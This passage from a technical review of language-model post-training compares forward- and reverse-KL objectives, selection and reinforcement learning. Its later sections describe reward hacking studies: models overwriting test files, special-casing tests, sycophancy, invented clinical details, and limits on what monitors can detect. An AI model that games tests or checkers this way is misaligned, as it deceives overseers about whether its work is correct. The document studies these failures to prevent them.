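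The bigram restriction explains only part of the collapse. A bigram model's last token depends only on the middle token, so the model must sometimes be wrong if it can reach the same middle token from two different first tokens. A bigram model that is always right can therefore reach each middle token from only one first token, so it can produce at most three of the nine accepted texts.

The restriction to bigram models does not force the model from three texts down to one. The texts 000, 111 and 222 hold about 51% of the filtered distribution, and 000 alone holds about 33%. By the −ln s rule for partial copies of a target, keeping all three gives a reverse KL of 0.67 nats, and keeping only 000 gives 1.11. A bigram model can get arbitrarily close to either solution. Keeping three texts therefore scores better than keeping one under the penalised objective at any small β, and the run at 0.01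 stopped at a worse solution than a bigram model can reach.

Dymetman found the same problem in a model without the bigram restriction, where the last token can depend on both earlier ones. This model can match the target, but exact gradient training from the base policy still collapsed at small β. Early in training, the reward for validity is so much larger than the penalty that the updates are nearly the same as in plain REINFORCE, which raises the probability of the most common correct answers fastest.

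The penalty is then too weak to bring back what the model has lost. In the toy model with one adjustable score per answer, the upward push on a correct answer's score, once the model is fully valid, is

β π_θ(y) × [ ln(π_0(y)/π_θ(y)) + KL(π_θ || π_0) ]

In the five-answer example, y1 has a base probability of 0.10. If its probability has dropped to 0.0001 and β is 0.01, the push on it is about 0.000008, more than 6,000 times smaller than at the start of training. Raising y1's probability would still improve the objective, but a run of ordinary length will not bring it back.

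In Dymetman's test, starting from the solution found at a moderate β instead of from the base policy substantially reduced the collapse, which confirms that the result depends on the optimization path. The forward-KL fit can't get stuck this way in these small models, because its loss is convex in the scores and gradient descent finds the best solution from any starting point. This isn't guaranteed for large neural networks. A forward-KL fit that stops early tends to keep too many wrong answers, whereas a reinforcement-learning run at small β can permanently lose correct ones.

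### Divergences between forward and reverse KL

The α-divergences form a continuous family with forward KL at one end and reverse KL at the other. For a model π and a target q, with α between 0 and 1,

D_α(π, q) = (1 − Σ_y π(y)^α q(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α))

The α-divergence approaches KL(q || π) as α approaches 0, and reverse KL, KL(π || q), as α approaches 1. Unlike reverse KL, it stays finite at every α below 1 even if the target q assigns zero probability to answers that the model π can give, so a developer can use the filtered distribution directly as the target.

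Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence from the filtered distribution q_f splits into a price for wrong answers and a price for changed proportions:

D_α(π_θ, q_f) = (1 − V^α) / (α(1 − α)) + V^α D_α(π_θ⁺, q_f)

When α is near 0, the first term is about −ln V, the penalty for errors under forward KL. When α is near 1, it is roughly (1 − V)/(1 − α). The corresponding penalty for errors in KL-penalised reinforcement learning is (1 − V)/β, so 1 − α plays much the same role as β. If 10% of answers are wrong (V = 0.9), the penalty is 0.11 nats under forward KL, 0.21 at α = 0.5 and 100 at α = 0.999.

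An example with three possible answers shows how the choice of divergence changes which model fits best. Two of the answers are correct and equally likely under the target. A spread model gives the two correct answers 33% each and is wrong 34% of the time. A peaked model gives them 80% and 10% and is wrong 10% of the time. Forward KL is lower for the spread model (0.42 against 0.57), but the α-divergence at α = 0.5 is lower for the peaked model (0.58 against 0.75).

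Their training method, α-DPG, extends KL-DPG to the whole family. It samples answers from the current model and gives each a reward of

(q_f(y)/π_θ(y))^(1−α) − 1

capped at 10. Wrong answers always get −1. For a correct answer that the model gives at a quarter of its target rate, the reward is 3 at an α of 0, 1 at 0.5 and 0.001 at 0.999. For a correct answer that it gives at twice the target rate, the rewards are −0.5, −0.29 and −0.0007. Near α = 1, therefore, all correct answers count the same and the method becomes REINFORCE with a baseline.

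### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on theorem proving, where Lean checks each proof and a user can easily discard failed attempts. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on Lean code. They used about 10,000 solvable problems from the public Lean Workbook collection and held out 200 for testing. Most runs lasted 200 steps and sampled four proofs for each of 128 problems per step.

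The researchers compared α-DPG with GRPO without a KL penalty, GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.1), and two methods designed to protect diversity. Of these two, pass@k training optimises pass@k directly, and the other adds a bonus for correct proofs to which the model assigns low probability. The researchers then sampled 256 proofs for each test problem. Premise entropy measures how varied the cited lemmas are.

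| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
| GRPO with unlikely-proof bonus | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
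| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

The results at the ends of the α range match the theory. At 0.999, α-DPG closely resembles GRPO without a penalty, with high precision and reduced coverage. At 0 and 0.25, α-DPG gains less precision but loses no coverage. GRPO clearly beats the starting model at one attempt, but the starting model overtakes it by 16 attempts, which reproduces an earlier result from another group.

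Pass@256 here counts how many of the 200 test problems a model solved at least once in 256 attempts. The starting model solved 173 and the GRPO model 162, so the GRPO model failed on at least 11 problems that the starting model had solved. Kruszewski and colleagues report only three such losses for α-DPG at 0.25 and for GRPO at a β of 0.1. The α-DPG model solved 177 problems, so it must also have solved seven that the starting model had not.

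The gains in coverage are too small to trust individually. A problem that a model solves in 0.3% of attempts has a 54% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@256 varies by chance. It was 84.5% at α = 0.95, 86.0% at 0.96, 81.5% at 0.97 and 83.5% at 0.98, and the differences between these neighbouring settings give a rough idea of the scatter. The two-point lead of α = 0.25 over the starting model is smaller than some of those differences, so it is weak evidence of a gain. GRPO's loss of 5.5 points is more convincing because three similar methods without a KL penalty also lost between 2 and 5.5 points.

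The GRPO run with a β of 0.1 complicates the case against reverse KL. It preserved coverage almost as well as the low-α runs and had similar precision. A β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000, so almost all answers in the target distribution are correct, but the trained model was right only 60.7% of the time. Unless the code scaled the penalty differently from the formula, the run stopped far short of its target, and some of its diversity may remain because the model had changed so little.

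The experiment covers only one task and one base model, and Kruszewski and colleagues say that the evidence for other tasks and larger models is limited. Because rewards are capped, the α = 0 run only approximates forward KL. Pass@k training and the bonus method used 16 problems per step instead of 128, so they made about a third of a pass through the training set, while the other methods made two or three passes. Dymetman is also an author of the Lean paper, so the toy model and the experiment aren't independent confirmations.

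Kruszewski and colleagues also ask whether a low α keeps diversity because the model family's best solution is different at low α or because training takes a different route, but their results cannot answer this. To test it, they suggest raising α gradually during training. If the final model kept more coverage than one trained at a high α throughout, the route would be responsible. In a small-scale experiment resembling this test, Dymetman started small-β training from a moderate-β solution, and the route did matter.

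### The cost of covering every good answer

Training a model to cover many correct answers takes longer than training it to give only one. Suppose a model has one adjustable score per answer and gives 100 answers with equal probability, of which 50 are correct. Under forward KL, each gradient step changes an answer's score in proportion to the gap between its target and current probabilities. For a correct answer in the target, this gap starts at 0.01 if the target is an even mix of all 50 correct answers, and at 0.99 if the target is that answer alone. Reaching 99% validity takes about 45 times as many small steps with the mixed target. The difference should be much smaller in real models, which share parameters between answers, so learning one correct solution helps with others.

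In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue that supervised methods for preference training shift probability slowly because they try to raise the probability of every high-reward answer, while methods that commit to a subset of good answers improve faster. They also find that it helps to use fresh samples from the current model and to push down the probability of poor answers.

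The benefit depends on how likely the starting model is to produce good answers. Tajwar and colleagues trained models on two separate tasks. One was to write replies as short as possible, which the starting model rarely did, and the other was to write replies of average length, which it did often. PPO improved faster with fresher samples in the short-reply task, but fresher samples made little difference in the average-length task. They conclude that supervised training on a fixed dataset can work well when high-reward answers are already likely under the starting model. For a yes/no filter, this means a high acceptance rate, where the filtered distribution is already close to the base policy.

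One test used Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, with a reward model standing in for human preferences. Sampling more often from the model being trained raised the reward for both REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression, a supervised method that weights each answer by exp(r/β). Part of the advantage of on-policy data is therefore independent of the direction of KL.

These experiments measure reward but not variety, so they don't contradict the Lean results. In the Lean experiment, α-DPG gained 6.5 points of pass@1 with α = 0 and 16.4 points with α = 0.999 in the same number of steps, which fits the claim that covering every good answer is slower. A longer run might narrow the gap, unless the model family prevents it.

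### Forward KL to the reference model

So far, forward KL has meant KL(q || π_θ), where q is a target built by selection. Some methods instead add a forward KL to the unfiltered starting model as a penalty in reinforcement learning. They maximise

E_{π_θ}[r] − η KL(π_0 || π_θ)

where η sets the strength of the penalty. If the model can represent any distribution, the best solution is

π(y) = η π_0(y) / (c − r(y))

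with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with the same reward are all multiplied by the same factor, so this penalty preserves the odds between correct answers, just as the usual reverse-KL penalty does.

Forward KL to the unfiltered model grows without limit as the probability of any of that model's answers approaches zero, including the wrong ones, so the best solution under this penalty keeps some wrong answers. With a base validity of 50% and an η of 0.1, it is wrong 4.8% of the time, and cutting that to 1% would take an η of about 0.02. At the same base validity, the best solution under the usual reverse-KL penalty with a β of 0.1 is wrong about 0.005% of the time. Forward KL to a filtered target doesn't force the model to keep wrong answers, because the target contains none.

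Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, avoid most of this problem by applying the penalty only to prompts that the starting model already answers correctly in at least six or seven of eight attempts, depending on the model. They train on the remaining prompts with ordinary reinforcement learning. For each easy prompt, they draw one more answer from the starting model. If it is correct, they store it and train on it; otherwise they drop the prompt.

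This penalty is therefore supervised fine-tuning on reward-selected samples from the base policy, added to reinforcement learning. On such easy prompts, the two meanings of forward KL are nearly the same, because filtering a model that is right 75% of the time changes it by only 0.29 nats. Li and colleagues call the penalty a form of rehearsal.

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 8,958 prompts to write SQL database queries. It was tested on BIRD, the benchmark that matches the training data, on Spider, a different SQL benchmark, and on six sets of maths problems. DAPO is a variant of GRPO. The greedy score comes from taking the most probable token at every step. The maths column averages pass@k over the six sets, with between 8 and 64 attempts per problem.

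| Model | BIRD, greedy | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Maths, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward-KL rehearsal | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon rehearsal | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward KL did clearly better than reverse KL away from the training data, but the two were level on BIRD. The methods also seem to differ in more than direction, since the forward penalty covers only easy prompts and the reverse-KL baseline is the standard kind. Li and colleagues also tried α-divergences, which test direction more fairly. Their α runs the opposite way, with forward KL at 1. Pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1 at an α of 0.2 to 82.5 at 0.5 and 83.6 at 0.8, and forward KL reached 85.7.

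More rehearsal increased coverage but reduced accuracy. When Li and colleagues applied a Jensen–Shannon penalty to every prompt, pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6, above the starting model's, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4, below plain GRPO's. They attribute the drop partly to prompts with only one correct sample, which the model can simply imitate. Based on the formula above, another possible cause is that a penalty towards the starting model also resists changes on prompts where that model is usually wrong.

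The evidence on reverse KL as a penalty is mixed. In the Lean experiment, a β of 0.1 kept coverage at the starting model's level, but pass@1 was about nine points lower than with no penalty. In the SQL experiment, the penalty was ten times weaker, and pass@16 on BIRD still fell by three points. Li and colleagues chose that strength because no β above 0.02 beat DAPO's accuracy. A strong enough reverse-KL penalty can evidently protect coverage, but neither experiment shows how much accuracy forward and reverse KL each lose for the same protection.

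Forward KL did not preserve everything either. Before further training on maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 56.7% of the 2025 AIME competition problems within 64 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 50.0% with forward-KL rehearsal and 40.0% with the reverse-KL penalty. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the forward-KL loss is two problems. On the easier sets, every method improved on the starting model.

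### Forgetting outside the training set

All these objectives average over the training prompts. If the training set contains only SQL questions, neither the reward nor the KL penalty is computed on maths problems, so the model's behaviour on them changes only as a side effect of training on SQL. Theorems about the filtered distribution do not cover these changes.

In the SQL experiment, average pass@k in maths fell by about eight points with GRPO and DAPO, and by twelve with the reverse-KL penalty. Some of the maths tests are tiny, but the drop also appears on Math500, a set of 500 problems, where the reverse-KL model's score fell from 81.2% to 70.8%. Forward-KL rehearsal kept the average at the starting model's level, even though it rehearsed only SQL answers.

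Surprisingly, a penalty for moving away from the starting model led to more forgetting than no penalty. Li and colleagues argue that reverse KL makes the model concentrate too heavily on the training data. That doesn't explain why adding a weak reverse-KL term should be worse than leaving it out, since both runs maximise the same reward. Differences between training runs may account for part of the four-point gap.

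Rehearsal needed little data. With the 692 prompts that the starting model answered correctly in all eight attempts (about 8% of the training set), the Jensen–Shannon version reached a pass@16 of 87.2 on Spider, compared with 80.6 for GRPO.

Li and colleagues also measured forgetting on individual problems. Models trained without rehearsal solved about 85% of the problems that the starting model had solved within eight attempts. This figure overstates the loss, because the starting model would not solve all the same problems again. A problem it solves in 10% of attempts has only a 57% chance of being solved in eight new attempts. Running the starting model twice would have shown how much of the missing 15% was due to chance.

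There is less evidence about training on selected samples alone. In the ReST-EM experiments, models retrained from the original in each round showed no major loss on BIG-Bench Hard, but there were no reinforcement-learning runs to compare them with. None of these experiments trained one model by selection and another by reinforcement learning to the same accuracy and then compared them on unrelated tasks.

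## What selection amplifies when the reward is wrong

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that an accepted answer is good. But checkers and reward models make mistakes, and selection keeps whatever passes, including answers that pass for bad reasons. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the measured reward by exploiting these mistakes instead of making the model better at the task.

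Suppose a programming problem comes with only a few tests, and 100 answers from the base policy turn out as follows:

- 27 are correct and pass.
- 3 are correct but fail, for instance because they run too slowly for the time limit.
- 5 are flawed but pass, because they simply return the outputs that the tests expect.
- 65 are wrong and fail.

The filter keeps 32 answers and multiplies the probability of each by 100/32, or 3.125. Correct answers rise from 30% to 84.4%, and flawed ones from 5% to 15.6%. The developer gets a model that is correct far more often but also cheats about three times as often. The target excludes the three correct answers that failed the filter, along with any approach that only they used.

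### Filtering once and ranking repeatedly

The table assumes that the model fits the selected answers exactly in every round. Under that assumption, repeating a yes/no filter leaves the flawed share at 15.6%. A reward model that ranks the answers can make that share much lower or much higher, depending on where it places the five flawed ones.

| Selection rule | Flawed share after one round | After two rounds |
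|---|---|---|
| Yes/no filter | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Best-of-16, random choice among passing answers | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Best-of-16, flawed answers ranked just below correct ones | 0.4% | almost 0 |
| Best-of-16, flawed answers ranked highest | 56% | over 99.99% |

The limits on amplification explain the difference. The filter treats all passing answers alike and can amplify an answer by a factor of at most 3.125. Best-of-16 can amplify one by a factor of up to 16, and its effect also compounds over rounds when it ranks the passing answers. If the 27 correct answers rank just below the flawed ones, 44% of the model's answers are correct after the first round, up from 30% for the base policy. A developer who measured real correctness only after that round would see an improvement, but the second round would undo it.

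Filtering is more dangerous than best-of-16 on hard prompts. If 0.1% of the base policy's answers are correct and 0.5% are flawed but pass, those flawed answers make up 83% of the target under filtering and at most 8% under best-of-16.

### Reinforcement learning with the same flawed checker

The target of KL-penalised reinforcement learning has the same 15.6% flawed share among passing answers, because the tilt raises them all equally. With a weak penalty, though, training may never reach that target. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the flawed share grows under exact gradient training on a yes/no reward without a penalty. Let s_C, s_F and s_R be the gradients of the log-probability that the model gives a correct, a flawed but accepted, and a rejected answer. Let f be the flawed share of accepted answers. The share grows exactly when

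(s_F − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + f ‖s_F − s_C‖² > 0

The second term is never negative and grows with f, so hacking can reinforce itself. The first term is positive when the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour flawed answers over correct ones. It can also be negative, in which case the flawed share may shrink.

In the toy model with one adjustable score per answer, the change in the flawed share of passing answers depends on which group is more concentrated on a few texts. If the 27 correct and 5 flawed answers are all different texts with a probability of 1% each, the flawed share stays at 15.6%. If the five flawed answers are the same text, that text has a probability of 5% and REINFORCE raises it fastest. By the time 99% of answers pass, it makes up about 99% of the passing ones. If instead the 27 correct answers are one text and the flawed ones differ,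 the flawed share falls below 0.1%. Real shortcuts often resemble the case with identical flawed answers, since one trick, such as overwriting the test file, works on every problem, while correct solutions differ from problem to problem.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task with this loophole. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can also edit the file that tests the result. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, about 1.2% of which were hacks. The filter rejected so few solutions that it barely increased the proportion of hacks.

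After five passes over this data, the trained models hacked at a rate close to zero, as expected from a good fit to data with 1.2% hacks. The researchers then ran GRPO with the same test as the reward, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended up hacking in over 96% of their answers. Without the fine-tuning stage, only two of eight models learned to hack under GRPO. At a rate of 1.2%, a batch of 32 answers contains at least one hack about a third of the time, and each hack receives full reward, so reinforcement learning could amplify the hacking that the models had picked up from the selected samples.

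The fine-tuning data also appear to have determined the kind of hack. Qwen2.5-7B overwrote the test in nearly every hack, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through GRPO alone, changed the target number. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the hacked examples. In another test with 2,000 examples, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacked examples between 5% and 20%, and higher shares led to earlier hacking. With 5% hacked examples, Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19%, well below the 60% it had reached without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on mostly clean examples may also protect a model from hacking.

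*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same task with demonstrations that include 10% hacks. Supervised fine-tuning on them produced little hacking but no meaningful gain in accuracy. The paper's method, VARL, combines the flawed reward with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the model's answers from the demonstrations. VARL nearly matched a model trained on the true reward, with very little hacking. The proposed explanation is that once hacks become common, the discriminator can identify them as typical of the model and lowers their reward. KL-DPG's weights similarly make answers less likely when the model gives them too often.

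These experiments suggest that one round of selection reproduces a flaw at roughly the rate it occurs in the data, while on-policy training can multiply that rate. However, the comparison is not fair. In *Countdown-Code*, the selected samples came from a different model and reinforcement learning followed the fine-tuning. In the second paper, the demonstrations were not the model's own selected output.

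### Reading the selected data

Dong and colleagues argue that RAFT helps to limit reward hacking because developers can monitor the selected samples. Developers can inspect the selected pool before training on it, and it contains flawed answers at the rate the model is about to learn. In the example, 20 random answers from the filtered pool include at least one flawed answer 97% of the time, compared with 64% for 20 unfiltered answers. If a reward model ranks the flawed answers highest, just five random answers from the best-of-16 pool include at least one flawed answer 98% of the time.

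Rare flaws are much harder to catch. If 1.2% of samples are hacks, as in *Countdown-Code*, someone who reads 20 samples has a 79% chance of seeing none, and would need to read 249 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reinforcement learning later amplified even that small share.

The reader also has to recognise the flaw, and the training data alone can't help with that. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are flawed. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so training runs identically and leaves the same record of samples, rewards, probabilities and gradients. No monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record, including a KL penalty, is guaranteed to reduce flawed answers without also reducing correct ones.

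The theorem allows for human inspection, because a person who reads the code and knows what it should do adds information that the record lacks. But it implies that automatic monitoring needs an independent source of information about correctness. Moya and colleagues use audits, which reveal whether some accepted answers are correct, to correct the gradient. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and the audit correction reversed the trend.

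### Do rank-based rewards resist hacking?

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that BOND's log-quantile reward resists hacking better than the usual reward because it depends only on the ranking of answers and mainly pushes the model away from bad ones. Dong and colleagues similarly hypothesise that ranking makes RAFT more robust to errors in the reward.

The first reason holds only for large errors. Suppose the reward model scores the five flawed answers higher than the other 95 by a margin m. Under the exponential tilt, the flawed share is 12.5% when m equals β and 99.9% when m is 10β. Under best-of-16, it is 56% for any margin. Ranking therefore limits the damage from a large overestimate but makes a small one much worse. The two rules give the same share when m is about 3.2β.

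The second reason holds only if the flawed answers rank low. Best-of-16 nearly eliminates them when they rank below the correct ones, as in the table, but if they rank highest, the log-quantile reward pushes the model away from all other answers, including the correct ones.

Repeating best-of-n selection also removes the limit on how much damage a wrong reward can do. Four exact rounds of best-of-2 raise the share of flawed samples to 56%, and six raise it to 96%, so J-BOND's moving anchor gives no lasting protection. Sessa and colleagues themselves warn that too large an n eventually causes over-optimisation.

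*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-n with PPO using the same imperfect reward model and a small Pythia model that summarised forum posts. A larger model judged each summary against one written by a person.

| Method | Win rate against human summaries | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 25.6% | – |
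| Best-of-16 | 28.4% | – |
| Best-of-128 | 34.2% | – |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| PPO without a penalty | 7.2% | 192.6 |

Best-of-n kept improving up to n = 128, while PPO without a penalty collapsed. The conjecture and the distance each method can move from its starting policy explain this difference equally well. Best-of-128 can have a KL divergence of at most 3.9 nats from the policy it samples, so it cannot reach the strange answers that PPO found. PPO with a penalty used the raw reward rather than ranks and did better than best-of-n. The experiment also selected samples when the model answered and did not train on them.

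Xu and colleagues also retrained the reward model to give low scores to the answers that best-of-n had picked under it, while still predicting the human preferences in the dataset. With the retrained model, best-of-64 rose from 32.0% to 39.2%, and PPO without a penalty rose from 7.2% to 40.8% at a KL of 114. Since best-of-n improved too, selecting by rank had not protected it from the reward model's errors.

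### When every label is correct

Even a perfect checker may not solve the problem. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on coding problems. Each prompt showed the test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating one input as a special case.

They first added an instruction to the prompts that the model should pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. With this instruction, the model hacked 28% of the time. They drew ten answers per problem, used an automatic judge to select the answers without hacks, and checked the selection by hand, which left 146 samples. Then they deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these samples.

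On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than before. A control model, trained on the same answers with the instruction left in the prompts, hacked less. The post gives the rates after training only in charts.

Correct labels fix the acceptance rule, but the samples still came from the instructed model, so their reasoning reflected the instruction even when the final code was honest. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one test was wrong in 20%. ThinkSafe uses the same method for a good purpose by sampling with an instruction to refuse and training without it.

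The target contains no hacks, so a model that matched it on every prompt would never hack, but a model that matches it only partially can hack more than before. Suppose the original model considers special-casing in 5% of its reasoning and does it in 40% of those cases, for a hack rate of 2%. If training raises the rate of considering it to 32% and lowers the rate of following through only to 20%, the hack rate rises to 6.4%. A model that already considers hacking most of the time has less room for that rate to rise. This fits the post's finding that the same data raised the hack rate of GPT-4o but lowered those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started high. For every model, training without the instruction still led to more hacking than training with it.

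Readers of the post raised several objections:

- One suspected that the filter had selected problems on which hacking was unnatural, so that talking about tests was the most hack-like behaviour left. Azarbal and colleagues replied that drawing ten answers per problem usually gave them an honest answer even where hacking was common.
- Another doubted that the labels were perfect. The automatic judge had indeed missed two or three special-cased programs, which the hand check removed. The effect had also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
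- Several asked for a run trained on the code alone, without the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that it would be valuable, and without it the role of the reasoning remains a plausible inference.
- A reply to the copy of the post on the Alignment Forum pointed out that filtering out hacks during training but not during testing is itself a change of distribution.

Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. In practice, the prompt used for sampling matters as much as the filter. In a follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, the same group reverses the swap by generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and training on them as if the prompts had permitted it. According to the abstract, this reduced special-casing, overwriting of evaluation functions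 and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), even though the training signal was still flawed.

### Choosing which answers to check

When checking answers by hand is expensive, a developer has to choose which ones to check. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study a cheap judge whose scores sometimes differ from an expensive true reward. The developer labels n answers with the true reward, uses them to correct the judge, and then trains against the corrected judge. Labelling samples from the base policy works badly when the judge's errors are on answers that policy rarely produces, because few of those answers get labelled.

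Their main bound covers the loss from training on the corrected judge r instead of the true reward h, measured by the penalised reward, E[h] − β KL(π || π_0). If the labelled answers come from a distribution ρ, then

loss ≤ (1/(2β)) × C × Var_ρ(h − r)

The variance measures the corrected judge's remaining error on answers drawn from ρ. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model, or any model on the path between it and the ideal one, and its probability under ρ. If training raises the probability of a set of flawed answers from 5% to 56%, C is at least 11 when the labelled samples come from the base policy.

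The true reward is unknown, so they consider a whole class of rewards close to the judge. For each answer, they take the highest probability that training on any reward in the class could give it, and normalise the results. A theorem from coding theory shows that this distribution, the envelope, minimises the worst-case C. For an answer with probability p under the model trained on the uncorrected judge, the envelope is proportional to

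p / ( p + (1 − p) exp(−σ/β) ), where σ is the smaller of M/√(p(1 − p)) and S

M limits how much the true reward varies around the judge, and S limits the range of the difference. The formula gives extra weight to answers that the judge-trained model rarely produces. To sample from the envelope, the developer draws from that model and accepts each answer with a probability that depends on p. This is the rejection sampling described earlier, except that acceptance depends on an answer's probability instead of its reward. The method requires first training a model on the flawed judge to find out where that judge fails.

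For long texts, p is so small that the formula multiplies every answer by nearly the same factor, unless exp(−S/β) is comparably small. When the factor is nearly constant, the envelope is almost the same as the judge-trained model. Dandapanthula and colleagues report that the reweighting is necessary when the judge overrates several kinds of bad answer by different amounts.

In their clinical experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote medical notes from consultation transcripts. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored the notes for completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, supplied the reference labels. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, and the researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with DPO.

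| Model after 128 training updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with base-policy notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

A set of eight notes from the base policy has only a 12% chance of including one with three or more invented vital signs, which explains why the rewritten instructions did not prevent the problem. The quality gap between the two corrected judges is 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). The gain over the untrained model is only 0.007, so the experiment is better evidence that envelope labels prevent harm than that they improve the notes.

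In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, choosing between the correct answer and the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time, and tilting it towards a judge that rewarded agreement raised its error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labelled samples from the base policy left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 from the envelope lowered it to 2.1%. Covering all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base policy.

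The second test computes the tilt exactly, without any training, and the theory assumes that post-training always reaches the exact tilt. Dandapanthula and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model stood in for physicians in the clinical experiment. The guarantee requires both the true reward and the corrected judge to be close to the original judge, an assumption they say a developer typically cannot verify.
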